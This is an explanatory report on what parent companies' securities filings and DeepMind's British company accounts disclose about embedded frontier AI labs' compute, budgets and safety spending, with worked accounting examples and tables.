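# Frontier AI labs inside large companies: what is disclosed about their computing power, budgets and safety spending

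## How a lab inside a large company gets its money and computing power

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Training these models takes so many chips and so much electricity that few organisations can pay for them alone, and many of the leading labs do so as part of a much larger company. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, the owner of Google, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is part of the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. Such a lab is an embedded lab, and the company that owns it is its parent. The parent earns its money from other businesses, such as advertising, cloud services, online shopping or satellite internet, and supplies the lab with staff, cash and compute. Compute is the processing capacity a lab uses to train, test and run its models. People measure it in chips, chip-hours, arithmetic operations,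 electrical power or money, depending on what they can count.

The parent also has a large influence on what the public learns. A listed parent must publish accounts, but these cover the whole group, and the lab's spending is only one part of the total. An outsider trying to estimate what the lab spends on research or safety has to start from that total, and most of the figures needed to narrow it down are private.

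### The labs and their parents

| Lab | Parent | Main models | Does the parent publish group accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Gemini | Yes |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Muse | Yes |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | MAI | Yes |
| Amazon's AGI group | Amazon | Nova | Yes |
| xAI | SpaceX | Grok | Yes, as a listed company since June 2026 |
| Qwen team | Alibaba | Qwen | Yes |
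| Seed | ByteDance | Seed | No, ByteDance is private |
| DeepSeek | None in the strict sense; it grew up beside the High-Flyer fund | DeepSeek | No |

The word "lab" covers quite different arrangements. Google DeepMind has its own name and public identity, but Alphabet does not use the name in *Item 1. Business*, the part of its annual report for 2025 that describes the company. Alphabet refers instead to research that it has "centralized" to develop frontier models for all its businesses.

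Meta Superintelligence Labs is newer. Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026) traces it to a telephone call between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. The team that builds the models has fewer than 200 people, and probably nearer 100, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg e virou peça-chave* (2026), and it relies on a far larger number of engineers and infrastructure staff elsewhere in Meta. The company as a whole plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). That total is a poor stand-in for the lab's budget, since dividing it by the size of the core team gives an unrealistic figure of roughly a billion dollars per person.

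xAI has changed hands most recently. It became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June. SpaceX now reports its AI business under the heading "Super Intelligence", which takes in models and applications as well as data centres and rented-out computing capacity, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype* describes. The parent may change again: committees of independent directors are studying a merger of SpaceX with the carmaker Tesla, though as of October they had agreed no terms.

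DeepSeek fits the definition only loosely. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 alongside High-Flyer, the Chinese quantitative hedge fund he had helped start, and the fund supplied the money and chips for its early work. High-Flyer has no consumer products, so DeepSeek's research hardly has to compete with products the way research does at Alphabet or Meta.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the usual contrast, are stand-alone labs that raise money from investors in their own name and buy most of their compute by contract. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that it would be the first stand-alone frontier lab to list, since OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and together with Microsoft they sell it computing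 power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. But because Anthropic is a separate company, it buys that computing power at an agreed price under a contract. According to AI Central, the prospectus shows that Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion over the years to July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion over the years to April 2036. Google DeepMind also runs on Google's machines, but no such contract is public.

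### From a purchase to a yearly cost

An embedded lab usually relies on its parent to raise money from investors, and the parent raises it for the whole company at once. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash and it spent $51.4 billion on long-lived assets, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. In the same quarter, the company sold $28.7 billion of bonds for "general corporate purposes" and raised another $12.4 billion from new shares. The bondholders lent to Alphabet, so they have no separate claim on Google DeepMind and no particular right to know what it costs.

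Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years. Alphabet's *Financial Statements Glossary* divides the company's capex into office space and technical infrastructure, which covers servers, network equipment and data centre land and buildings. Capex counts payments when they are made, so it can rise or fall between quarters just because a supplier's bill is due a few weeks earlier or later.

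Because a server lasts several years, accountants spread its price over those years instead of charging it all against the first year's profit. The amount charged each year is called depreciation. Alphabet generally spreads the cost of servers and network equipment evenly over six years, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025. It spreads the cost of buildings over seven to 40 years and does not depreciate land. Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, so a company can spend billions on a half-finished data centre before recording any depreciation on it. Once depreciation starts, part of the charge goes into the cost of revenues and part into research and development expenses.

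Depreciation lags behind capex, and the lag is large when spending grows fast. Alphabet's quarterly capex more than doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, so much of the depreciation it now reports comes from older and smaller purchases. The six-year lifespan is also a judgement, which Alphabet adopted for its servers in January 2023 after reviewing how long they last. If it had chosen four years, annual depreciation on the same servers would be 50% higher.

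Besides depreciation, the cost of compute includes electricity, network capacity and the wages of data centre staff. The company records these other costs as expenses in the year it pays them.

### Sharing out the pool

A lab inside a large company usually shares data centres with the rest of the company. Alphabet describes a single technical infrastructure that powers Search and YouTube, supports its cloud customers, and enables research and model development. Sharing allows a chip that trains a model one month to answer users' questions the next, and one pool needs less spare capacity than several separate ones. It also means that many machines are not permanently assigned to the lab. Instead, the lab has a claim on machine time, which it has to negotiate with the product teams.

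SpaceX shares its computing power even more widely. It spent $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion in capital expenditure on AI in the third quarter of 2026, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Few other parent companies disclose this split. But the AI business earns its revenue mainly by renting capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. The $16.4 billion therefore pays for machines that serve xAI's competitors as well as those that train Grok, and the total alone doesn't show how much goes to each.

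Engineers and executives decide who gets machine time, and the finance department then decides whose budget bears the cost. Alphabet manages technical infrastructure centrally and assigns the cost to its businesses "generally based on usage, headcount, or revenue", according to the notes to its financial statements. The choice matters a good deal for a lab, because a research group has few employees and almost no revenue of its own but runs an enormous number of chips. A rule based on usage would make the lab look expensive, while one based on headcount or revenue would make it look cheap.

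Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models, including the infrastructure they use, under "Alphabet-level activities", which is separate from the businesses whose results it publishes individually. But it lists the Gemini app as a Google Services product. Building a model and running it for the public are therefore reported, at least in part, under different headings, though both use the same pool.

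### An invented example

An imaginary company buys $60 billion of servers in one year and expects them to last six years. All the figures in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

Depreciation is $60 billion ÷ 6 = $10 billion a year. The company's AI lab uses a quarter of the machine time, so its share is $2.5 billion a year. Safety work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, accounts for 4% of that, or $100 million.

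Now suppose that one subsidiary owns the servers and the lab is another subsidiary. The data-centre subsidiary bills the lab $2.5 billion. In their separate accounts, the data-centre subsidiary records this as revenue and the lab records it as an expense. Such bills are called recharges, and they make up a large part of DeepMind's British accounts. When the parent prepares accounts for the whole group, it adds the two subsidiaries together and removes any charges between them, a process called consolidation. The revenue and the expense cancel, leaving only the group's dealings with the outside world, which are the payment to the chipmaker and, year by year, the $10 billion of depreciation.

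The group accounts would be the same even if the data-centre subsidiary added a 10% margin and charged $2.75 billion, because the group cancels internal charges at any price. Without this rule, a company could inflate its sales by selling to itself. Alphabet applies the rule in the usual way, eliminating all balances and transactions between its own companies. If the lab and the data centres belong to the same legal entity, there may be no invoice to cancel, only an entry in an internal report.

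When Google sells computing time to Anthropic, the payment counts towards Google Cloud's revenue, but Google reports no such revenue when Google DeepMind uses the same kind of chip for the same number of hours. As a result, the public can learn more about the computing power Google supplies to a rival than about what it supplies to its own lab.

| Invented figure | How it arises | Would an outsider normally see it? |
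|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Purchase of servers | Yes, as part of capex |
| $10 billion a year | Spread over six years | No, it merges with depreciation on everything else the group owns |
| $2.5 billion a year | The lab's quarter of machine time | No |
| $100 million a year | 4% of the lab's use | No |

An outsider can't estimate the bottom row closely from the top row. Someone who knew the $60 billion and the six years, and guessed that the lab's share was between 10% and 50% and the safety share between 1% and 10%, would put annual safety spending between $10 million and $500 million, a fiftyfold range.

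### Four quantities

Four unknowns, or partial unknowns, lie between a parent's accounts and a lab's spending on safety.

The total that companies publish is the parent's, reported as capital expenditure, depreciation or research and development expense. These figures cover different things over different periods, so anyone making a claim about "AI spending" should specify which one they mean.

The lab's share is the part of the total that the embedded lab uses, including machine time, salaries and cash. Its size depends on who is counted as part of the lab. At Meta, the share would be much larger if it included the engineers who keep the training runs going as well as the core team of model builders.

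A lab divides its compute between research, which includes training and testing models, and serving users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic, a stand-alone lab, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use made up at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Sharing compute therefore makes spending on research hard to separate from spending on users, even at a lab with no parent company. The two are harder to separate at Alphabet, whose cost of revenues includes the machines that run Search, YouTube and the cloud business as well as those that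 answer Gemini users' questions.

The safety share is the hardest of the four, partly because it depends on which total it is measured against. If $1.5 billion of the invented lab's $2.5 billion goes on research and the rest on serving users, the same $100 million is 4% of the lab's compute and nearly 7% of its research compute, and a company could truthfully quote either figure. There is also no agreed definition of safety spending. In June 2026 Meta Superintelligence Labs took on the team of Virtue AI, a start-up that tested AI systems for weaknesses and built guardrails for businesses that use them. Some people would count that as safety work and others as product security. Two of the founders were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the lab, and the third to the head of Meta's long-standing research group FAIR, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Their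 cost may well have fallen under more than one budget even inside Meta. The company had never disclosed the terms of the hiring when it parted with the team about four months later.

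## What parent companies' securities filings show

A company with publicly traded shares in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The accounts are audited in the annual report (Form 10-K) but not in the quarterly report (Form 10-Q). Before selling shares to the public for the first time, a company files a Form S-1, which includes its prospectus. Executives certify the regular reports and investors can sue over serious misstatements, so the figures in them are more dependable than an executive's remark in an interview or an unnamed source's account.

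How much a parent company's filings show about its AI lab depends largely on how the company divides its business internally. Under the same disclosure rule, SpaceX publishes an operating result and capital expenditure for the business that contains xAI, while Alphabet publishes neither for Google DeepMind.

### The rule on segments

The accounting rule ASC 280 requires a listed company to publish results for its main parts, as defined by how the company's own management looks at them. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose standards the SEC recognises, sets the rule.

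A part of a company is an operating segment if it meets three conditions. Its business activities must be able to bring in revenue, even if only from other parts of the company. The chief operating decision maker, usually the chief executive but sometimes a committee, must regularly review its results to judge its performance and decide what resources to give it. And separate financial information about it must exist. If an operating segment is large enough, it becomes a reportable segment, and the company must publish its results. The usual threshold is 10% of the segments' combined revenue, profit or assets.

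FASB adopted this "management approach" in 1997 so that investors could see a company much as its managers do, but it means two companies in the same business can report it quite differently. A research lab that works for the rest of the company and sells nothing may fail the first condition, and under ASC 280 a headquarters or a functional department may belong to no segment. The company can then put the lab's costs in a leftover line between the segments' profits and the group's total. The chief executive may well receive detailed figures on the lab every month, but that alone doesn't make it a segment.

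In November 2023 FASB amended its segment reporting rule to require more detail about costs. Many companies had published only revenue and profit for each segment, so readers had to calculate total costs by subtraction. Companies must now list the significant expenses that the chief operating decision maker regularly sees for each segment and describe what makes up the rest. They must also give that person's title and explain how he or she uses the profit figure. Companies with calendar financial years first applied the change in their annual reports for 2024 and extended it to quarterly reports in 2025. The change also covers companies with a single segment, which matters for stand-alone labs.

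A further rule, which FASB issued in November 2024, covers the company-wide income statement. It takes effect for annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026 and quarterly periods beginning after 15 December 2027, so Alphabet should first apply it in its annual report for 2027, due in early 2028. Under each main expense heading, such as research and development, a company will have to show how much went on employee pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets and purchases of inventory, and describe the rest in words. Alphabet's report should therefore show how much depreciation, mostly on servers and data centres, falls within research and development across the whole group, with no separate figure for Google DeepMind.

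### Alphabet's leftover line

Alphabet reports three business segments: Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube; Google Cloud; and Other Bets, which covers non-Google ventures such as the robotaxi company Waymo. It reports costs that it doesn't assign to any segment under Alphabet-level activities. Alphabet says its chief operating decision maker is Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, who judges the segments mainly by comparing their operating income with the annual plan.

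DeepMind was part of Alphabet's Other Bets until the end of 2022. When Alphabet merged it with Google's Brain research team in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, it told investors it would report the new group within its unallocated corporate costs. Alphabet still places its central AI research there in the management discussion section of its 2025 annual report.

Losses from Alphabet-level activities have grown quickly, from $9.19 billion in 2023 to $10.54 billion in 2024 and $16.76 billion in 2025. Most of the acceleration came late in this period, with a loss of $5.89 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, more than twice the $2.78 billion of a year earlier (Alphabet, 2026). *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a loss of $7.66 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $4.47 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Because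 these activities have almost no revenue, their losses roughly equal their costs.

A department that builds models for other departments need not count as an operating segment, and the 10% threshold for profit or loss applies only to parts of the company that do. In 2025 Google Services and Google Cloud together made an operating profit of $153.3 billion, so the threshold was about $15.3 billion. Alphabet-level activities as a whole would have passed it, so size can't explain why Alphabet's central AI research isn't a segment.

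The 2023 amendment has made little difference to what is disclosed about the lab, because Alphabet-level activities are not a segment. Alphabet now divides the costs of Google Services for 2025 into $45.1 billion of employee pay and $158.2 billion of other costs, and those of Google Cloud into $22.1 billion and $22.7 billion. It doesn't divide the costs of Alphabet-level activities, so an outsider can't tell how much of them pays for researchers and how much for chips.

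An outsider also cannot find the lab's share of the machines in the balance sheet. Alphabet says it does not evaluate its segments "using asset information". ASC 280 generally requires a company to publish a segment's assets only if the chief operating decision maker sees them, so this also explains why Alphabet publishes no capex by segment. It does report long-lived assets by geography. At the end of 2025 it held $195.3 billion of them in the United States and $66.5 billion elsewhere. These figures show roughly where the data centres are, but not which part of the company uses them.

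Alphabet discloses more about some of its outside investments than about its own AI lab. In the third quarter of 2026, it booked an $8.7 billion loss on its equity holdings and attributed the loss to its stake in SpaceX, the parent of a rival lab, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). Investors have no comparable figure for what Alphabet's own lab costs it each quarter.

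### Why the line is not the lab's cost

It is tempting to treat $16.76 billion as Google DeepMind's budget for 2025. The real cost could be lower or higher.

Spending on AI research could be lower than the loss in Alphabet-level activities because that line also includes philanthropy, shared finance, human resources and legal costs, and certain fines and settlements. Alphabet also records severance pay and the cost of giving up office space there rather than in its segments. In 2023, after announcing about 12,000 job cuts, it recorded roughly $3.9 billion in severance and office charges, which would be more than 40% of that year's loss in Alphabet-level activities. Treating the whole line as AI research would overstate the research in 2023 and probably understate how fast it grew afterwards.

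Currency hedging also distorts the line slightly. Alphabet buys financial contracts to protect its foreign revenue from exchange-rate changes, and it does not assign the resulting gains and losses to any segment. A $236 million hedging gain made the line's 2023 loss smaller than the underlying costs, and a $127 million hedging loss made its 2025 loss larger.

Google DeepMind could also cost more than the amount on the line. Alphabet includes only "certain" shared AI research there and does not publish how it decides which research qualifies. In October 2024, Google moved the team that develops the Gemini app into Google DeepMind, but Alphabet lists the app as a Google Services product. The costs of Google Services may therefore include some of the lab's staff. The costs of researchers who adapt models for Search or for cloud customers could also fall outside the line. Alphabet publishes nothing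 that matches its organisation chart to its accounts.

For computing power, the line includes what Alphabet calls "technical infrastructure usage costs", meaning the lab's assigned share of depreciation, energy and other running costs. It doesn't include the rent Alphabet loses when the lab trains a model on chips that Google Cloud could have rented to a customer. When chips are scarce, that lost rent could be much larger than the depreciation.

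### What the totals do establish

Although the line doesn't reveal the lab's cost, it does fit exactly into Alphabet's total. Revenue of $402.8 billion less operating income of $129.0 billion gives $273.8 billion of costs for 2025. Alphabet divides this sum in two ways. The income statement splits it by purpose, into the cost of revenues, research and development, marketing and administration. The segment note splits it by business:

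| Part of Alphabet | Costs in 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Google Services | 203.3 |
| Google Cloud | 44.8 |
| Other Bets | 9.1 |
| Alphabet-level activities, without hedging | 16.6 |
| Total | 273.8 |

Alphabet does not publish the two splits combined, so readers can't look up how much research and development each business pays for, but they can calculate a limit. Research and development cost $61.1 billion in 2025. Even if all $16.6 billion of Alphabet-level activities were research, the remaining $44.5 billion, or 73%, would belong to Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets. The shared AI research that Alphabet includes in Alphabet-level activities is therefore at most about 27% of its research and development spending.

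Alphabet describes its Alphabet-level activities as "primarily" reflecting shared AI research and development. If "primarily" means more than half, that research cost between $8.3 billion and $16.6 billion in 2025. This range applies to Google DeepMind only if the spending in this accounting category is largely the same as the lab's spending.

Three other totals often appear in discussions of Alphabet's AI spending, and they grew at very different rates.

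| Alphabet, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in Alphabet-level activities | 10.5 | 16.8 | +59% |
| Research and development expenses | 49.3 | 61.1 | +24% |
| Depreciation of property and equipment | 15.3 | 21.1 | +38% |
| Capital expenditure | 52.5 | 91.4 | +74% |

Adding these figures together would count some costs twice, because much of the shared AI research is also included in research and development expenses, which include some of the depreciation. Research and development expenses are also a loose measure of AI work. Alphabet attributes $6.9 billion of their 2025 increase to employee pay and $2.4 billion to depreciation, and part of the increase in pay came from a revaluation of Waymo's stock awards.

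Capex leaves out machines that a company rents, though it seems closer to compute. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had committed to pay $58.5 billion over the full terms of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres. In October 2026 its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned that using other companies' cloud capacity would reduce profit margins in the near term, The Business Times reported.

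### SpaceX's AI segment

SpaceX has three reportable segments: Space, Connectivity and AI (since renamed Super Intelligence). The AI segment earns revenue from outside customers, so it fits the definition of a segment much more easily than a central research group would.

The figures include periods before SpaceX owned xAI, which had itself acquired the social network X on 28 March 2025. Because the companies were under common control, SpaceX revised its past accounts to treat them as one group throughout, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

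| Period | AI segment's operating result, $ billion | AI segment's capex, $ billion | SpaceX's total capex, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −3.97 | 0.46 | 4.42 |
| 2024 | −1.56 | 5.63 | 11.16 |
| 2025 | −6.36 | 12.73 | 20.74 |
| First quarter of 2026 | −2.47 | 7.72 | 10.11 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −1.26 | 15.8 | 18.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +0.43 | 16.44 | 19.59 |

The figures up to March 2026 come from the prospectus SpaceX published before its listing. The second-quarter loss comes from The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026), and that quarter's capital spending comes from ICT Business' news round-up *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe*. The third-quarter figures are from Pulso's *SpaceX perdió 1.084 mdd al tercer trimestre de 2026* (2026). The segment's capital spending in the first nine months of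 2026 was about $40 billion, more than three times its total for all of 2025.

SpaceX also reports how much electricity its AI computers can draw. The capacity rose from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later and about 1 gigawatt in March 2026. By the end of September it had reached 1.7 gigawatts, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on prices or assumptions about how long a server lasts.

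The segment's results also put an upper limit on xAI's running costs, which is not possible for Google DeepMind. The segment's revenue in 2025 was $3.2 billion, according to the venture investor Tunguz. Adding the operating loss of $6.4 billion gives costs of about $9.6 billion. xAI's expenses for the year can't have been higher than that, as long as SpaceX charges all of them to this segment. The limit includes depreciation but not the full price of machines bought that year, which is in the $12.7 billion of capital expenditure.

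The prospectus also reports a more flattering measure of profit, Segment Adjusted EBITDA, which puts the AI business's 2025 loss at $1.24 billion. SpaceX excludes $3.57 billion of depreciation and amortisation, $1.06 billion of share-based pay and $487 million of restructuring charges from this measure. It is a poor guide to what an AI lab costs because it leaves out much of the cost of chips and researchers, the two things a lab spends most on, though it may help investors compare businesses.

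### What still hides xAI

The segment includes the social network X as well as the xAI lab. X sells advertising and subscriptions, and needs its own staff and servers. The oldest figures are mostly about X. Of the $3.97 billion loss in 2023, $3.78 billion came from an impairment, an accounting charge for assets that have lost value. That charge almost certainly relates to X, because xAI was founded that year and could hardly have owned assets on that scale. In the first quarter of 2026, X and xAI together brought in $818 million, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Total costs for that quarter were therefore about $3.3 billion, but these figures don't separate the network from the lab.

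Since May 2026 the segment has also rented out computing capacity on a large scale, under an agreement to supply Anthropic from Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's data centres in Memphis. According to SpaceX, the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, and either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity while keeping the option of taking it back for its own work. The share of the machines available to xAI can therefore change within a few months, without necessarily affecting capex.

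SpaceX's later results are consistent with these terms. In the second quarter, 19.5% of its $7.8 billion revenue, or about $1.5 billion, came from an unnamed "Customer B", which The Next Web took to be Anthropic. Two months at the full price would have been $2.5 billion, so the lower sum fits the reduced opening fee. At the full price, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue of $7.6 billion.

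The rental business makes the segment's profit nearly useless for judging the lab's finances. The segment went from a $1.7 billion loss in the third quarter of 2025 to a $431 million profit a year later, mostly because other AI developers were renting its machines. Subtracting profit from revenue still gives an upper limit on the lab's spending, about $7.1 billion for the quarter, but that figure now includes the cost of running computers for Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. The published result is consistent with xAI spending either more or less on research than a year earlier. In this respect, the 2025 figures are better evidence about the lab than the newer ones, because X was then the main other business in the segment.

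In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply computing power to Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, and to work with it on models, including Grok. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in the third quarter, and Cursor's sales and costs now count towards the segment. Investors could read about the compute agreement when it was an outside contract, but it is now internal, and SpaceX removes any payment for compute between the two companies when it consolidates its accounts.

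Rocket launches may also eventually make the AI segment's spending harder to separate from the Space segment's. SpaceX plans to put data centres in orbit and expects to set aside much of its launch capacity for the AI segment. When it launches its own Starlink satellites, the Space segment records no revenue, and SpaceX adds the launch cost to the satellites' value as assets. If it treats orbital computers the same way, the AI segment's capex will include launches at cost, while an outside lab would pay the market price.

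### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba

Meta reports one expensive, research-heavy unit separately, but not its AI lab. Reality Labs, which develops virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, has been a reportable segment since late 2021, so Meta discloses its losses every quarter. It lost about $19 billion in 2025 on revenue of roughly $2 billion. Meta's other segment, Family of Apps, contains Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The two segments add up to the company's whole operating income, with no leftover line like Alphabet's, so the cost of Meta Superintelligence Labs must fall within one or both of them. Most of it probably reduces the profit of Family of Apps, which is so large that a difference of several billion dollars in the lab's cost would not stand out.

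Microsoft reports three segments, for workplace software, cloud services and personal computing, none of which corresponds to Microsoft AI. The company has said in past annual reports that it does not assign assets to segments for internal purposes. Its accounts have disclosed more about OpenAI, in which it owns a large minority stake. For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. It had to report that share because of its minority stake, but it did not have to publish a similar figure for Microsoft AI, which it owns outright.

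Amazon reports three segments, which are North America, International and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It publishes assets and additions to property for each, so outsiders can see how much it invests in AWS, but they can't separate the machines that train Amazon's Nova models from those that customers rent. Alibaba, which files with the SEC as a foreign company, has long reported its cloud business as a segment. The Qwen models came out of that business, and any Qwen development costs that Alibaba charges to it are combined with the results of selling ordinary cloud services.

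### Parents that publish nothing, and labs without parents

Private parent companies do not have to publish even group-wide totals. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, files no annual report with the SEC, so most public figures for its AI spending come from press reports. DeepSeek's original backer, High-Flyer, is also private. xAI's data centres attracted wide attention in 2024, but investors could not see the AI segment's capital spending for that year, $5.6 billion, until SpaceX published its prospectus in May 2026. A subsidiary's accounts can provide some of the missing figures if its home country requires it to file them, as Britain does for DeepMind.

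When a lab is a stand-alone company, the company's accounts are also the lab's accounts. If it operates as a single segment, the 2023 amendment requires it to list the significant expenses that its chief executive regularly reviews, and these are the lab's own expenses rather than those of a search engine or a social network. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 gives much more detail than anything Alphabet publishes about Google DeepMind. No filing would let an outsider divide Google DeepMind's compute between research and serving users, as Tom's Hardware did for Anthropic.

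Anthropic's figures could help an outsider judge whether an estimate for a lab inside a larger company is plausible, since both kinds of lab need chips and researchers. But they can't replace the missing data. Anthropic pays its suppliers a price that includes their profit, while Google DeepMind bears an assigned share of Alphabet's costs, so the same training run could look considerably cheaper in Alphabet's accounts than in Anthropic's. OpenAI has not yet provided comparable figures, and the closest substitute in a securities filing has been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses.

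### Safety spending

Neither the segment note nor the management discussion in Alphabet's 2025 annual report gives an amount for AI safety. SpaceX's tables of segment results and capital spending have no line for it either. US accounting rules require a company to publish its total research and development expense but not to break it down by project or aim. The coming rule on expenses won't change this, because it sorts costs by what the company bought, so a safety researcher's salary will be counted with all other employee pay.

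The segment rule would require a company to disclose a safety figure only if the chief operating decision maker regularly received it as an expense of a reportable segment and the company considered it significant. The rule would not cover safety work within Alphabet's shared AI research, because that research is part of Alphabet-level activities, which are not a segment.

The parent companies' size makes disclosure of safety spending even less likely. Companies must disclose material information, which is information a reasonable investor would consider important. Auditors often start with a rule of thumb of 5% of pre-tax profit, though SEC staff have warned against relying on that alone. Alphabet's pre-tax profit in 2025 was $158.8 billion, 5% of which is $7.9 billion. A $1 billion safety budget would be enormous for a research field but only about 0.6% of that profit, so Alphabet could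 double or eliminate it without noticeably changing its reported results.

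## What a lab's own company accounts show: DeepMind Technologies Limited

Alphabet's filings give no figures for Google DeepMind, but one of the lab's British companies, DeepMind Technologies Limited, has to publish its own accounts. The company dates from September 2010, according to Companies House, the British company register. Google bought it in 2014 and kept it as a separate legal company.

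Under the Companies Act 2006, almost every British limited company, including one wholly owned by a foreign group, must file annual accounts with the public register, where anyone can read them for free. People who lend or sell to a limited company can normally claim only against that company's assets, so the law lets them see what it owns and owes. The United States has no such general rule, and an American company without publicly traded securities usually publishes no accounts. A division that isn't a separate company has no accounts of its own to publish. Google Brain was such a division until the 2023 merger and left no comparable record of its costs.

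A private British company must file its accounts within nine months of the end of its financial year. DeepMind's 2025 accounts were therefore due by 30 September 2026, but no figures from them had been found by early December, so the latest available figures are for 2024.

### Who pays DeepMind

The company's turnover (revenue) was £1,325 million in 2024, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. Other Alphabet companies paid all of it, for research and development. It doesn't measure what customers pay for Gemini or any other product.

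In the early years these payments covered only a small part of the company's costs. DeepMind reported at the time that turnover rose from £40 million in 2016 to £54 million in 2017, while administrative expenses, which covered nearly all its costs, rose from £164 million to £334 million. Turnover reached about £103 million in 2018, £266 million in 2019 and £826 million in 2020, when the company made its first profit. The 2024 balance sheet still shows £559 million of accumulated losses, alongside a capital contribution of £1,115 million from the group.

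Turnover has exceeded expenses in every year since then.

| Year | Turnover, £ million | Administrative expenses, £ million | Turnover ÷ expenses | Profit after tax, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 1.09 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 1.07 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 1.10 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 1.19 | 174 |

Turnover fell by 21% in 2022, rose by 41% in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024, which would be erratic for a business that sold to the public. Costs moved in the same direction as turnover each time. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) attributes the 2022 fall in expenses to lower staff costs, including share-based pay. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) attributes the 2023 rise to higher staff costs.

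### Cost-plus pricing

Turnover follows costs because the group pays through a cost-plus arrangement, in which a subsidiary bills the group for what it has spent plus a margin. If it spends £100 and the margin is 10%, it charges £110 and reports a profit of £10. If its costs double, its turnover and profit double too.

Groups use such arrangements largely for tax reasons. Tax authorities expect related companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would, and an outside firm doing research under contract would want to cover its costs and make some profit. The margin therefore helps to determine how much of Alphabet's profit Britain can tax. An outsider cannot tell from it whether the research succeeded or whether Google earned money from it.

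DeepMind states in its 2024 accounts that it "incorporates a margin in the calculation of its service fees" and bases revenue on financial results agreed between the parties. It does not use the term "cost-plus", but these statements and the ratios in the table point clearly to cost-plus pricing or something very close to it.

The ratio of turnover to expenses rose from 1.10 in 2023 to 1.19 in 2024, so profit after tax grew by 54% even though turnover shrank. DeepMind gives no reason for the wider margin. It may add a margin to staff costs and pass other costs on unchanged, which would explain part of the rise, since staff became a larger part of total costs. It can't explain all of it, because the surplus of turnover over expenses also grew relative to staff costs, from about 16% to 21%. The group may have changed the terms, or the 2024 fee may have included a correction to an earlier estimate.

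### The costs that disappeared in 2024

The accounts give one large component of administrative expenses, "staff costs and other related costs". Subtracting it from the total leaves everything else.

| £ million, rounded | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and related costs | 826 | 1,012 | +186 |
| All other administrative expenses | 564 | 102 | −462 |
| Total | 1,391 | 1,114 | −276 |

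The total fell even though staff costs rose by 22%, because other costs dropped by more than four-fifths. DeepMind attributes the fall to lower recharges from other Alphabet companies. According to a note in the accounts, staff costs consist entirely of recharges from the group. Since those rose, the reduction of hundreds of millions of pounds must have been in recharges for something else, which DeepMind doesn't name in the accounts.

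Compute is the most likely explanation for the missing £462 million, although this is an inference. When DeepMind's costs doubled in 2017, it listed technical infrastructure first among the reasons, ahead of staff. A lab that trains large models on its parent's machines would also probably receive a large bill if the parent charged for their use. If compute did account for most of the missing sum, it's more plausible that another Alphabet company began paying for the machines directly than that the lab stopped using them. Google was training successive versions of Gemini in 2024, and Alphabet's capital expenditure was rising steeply.

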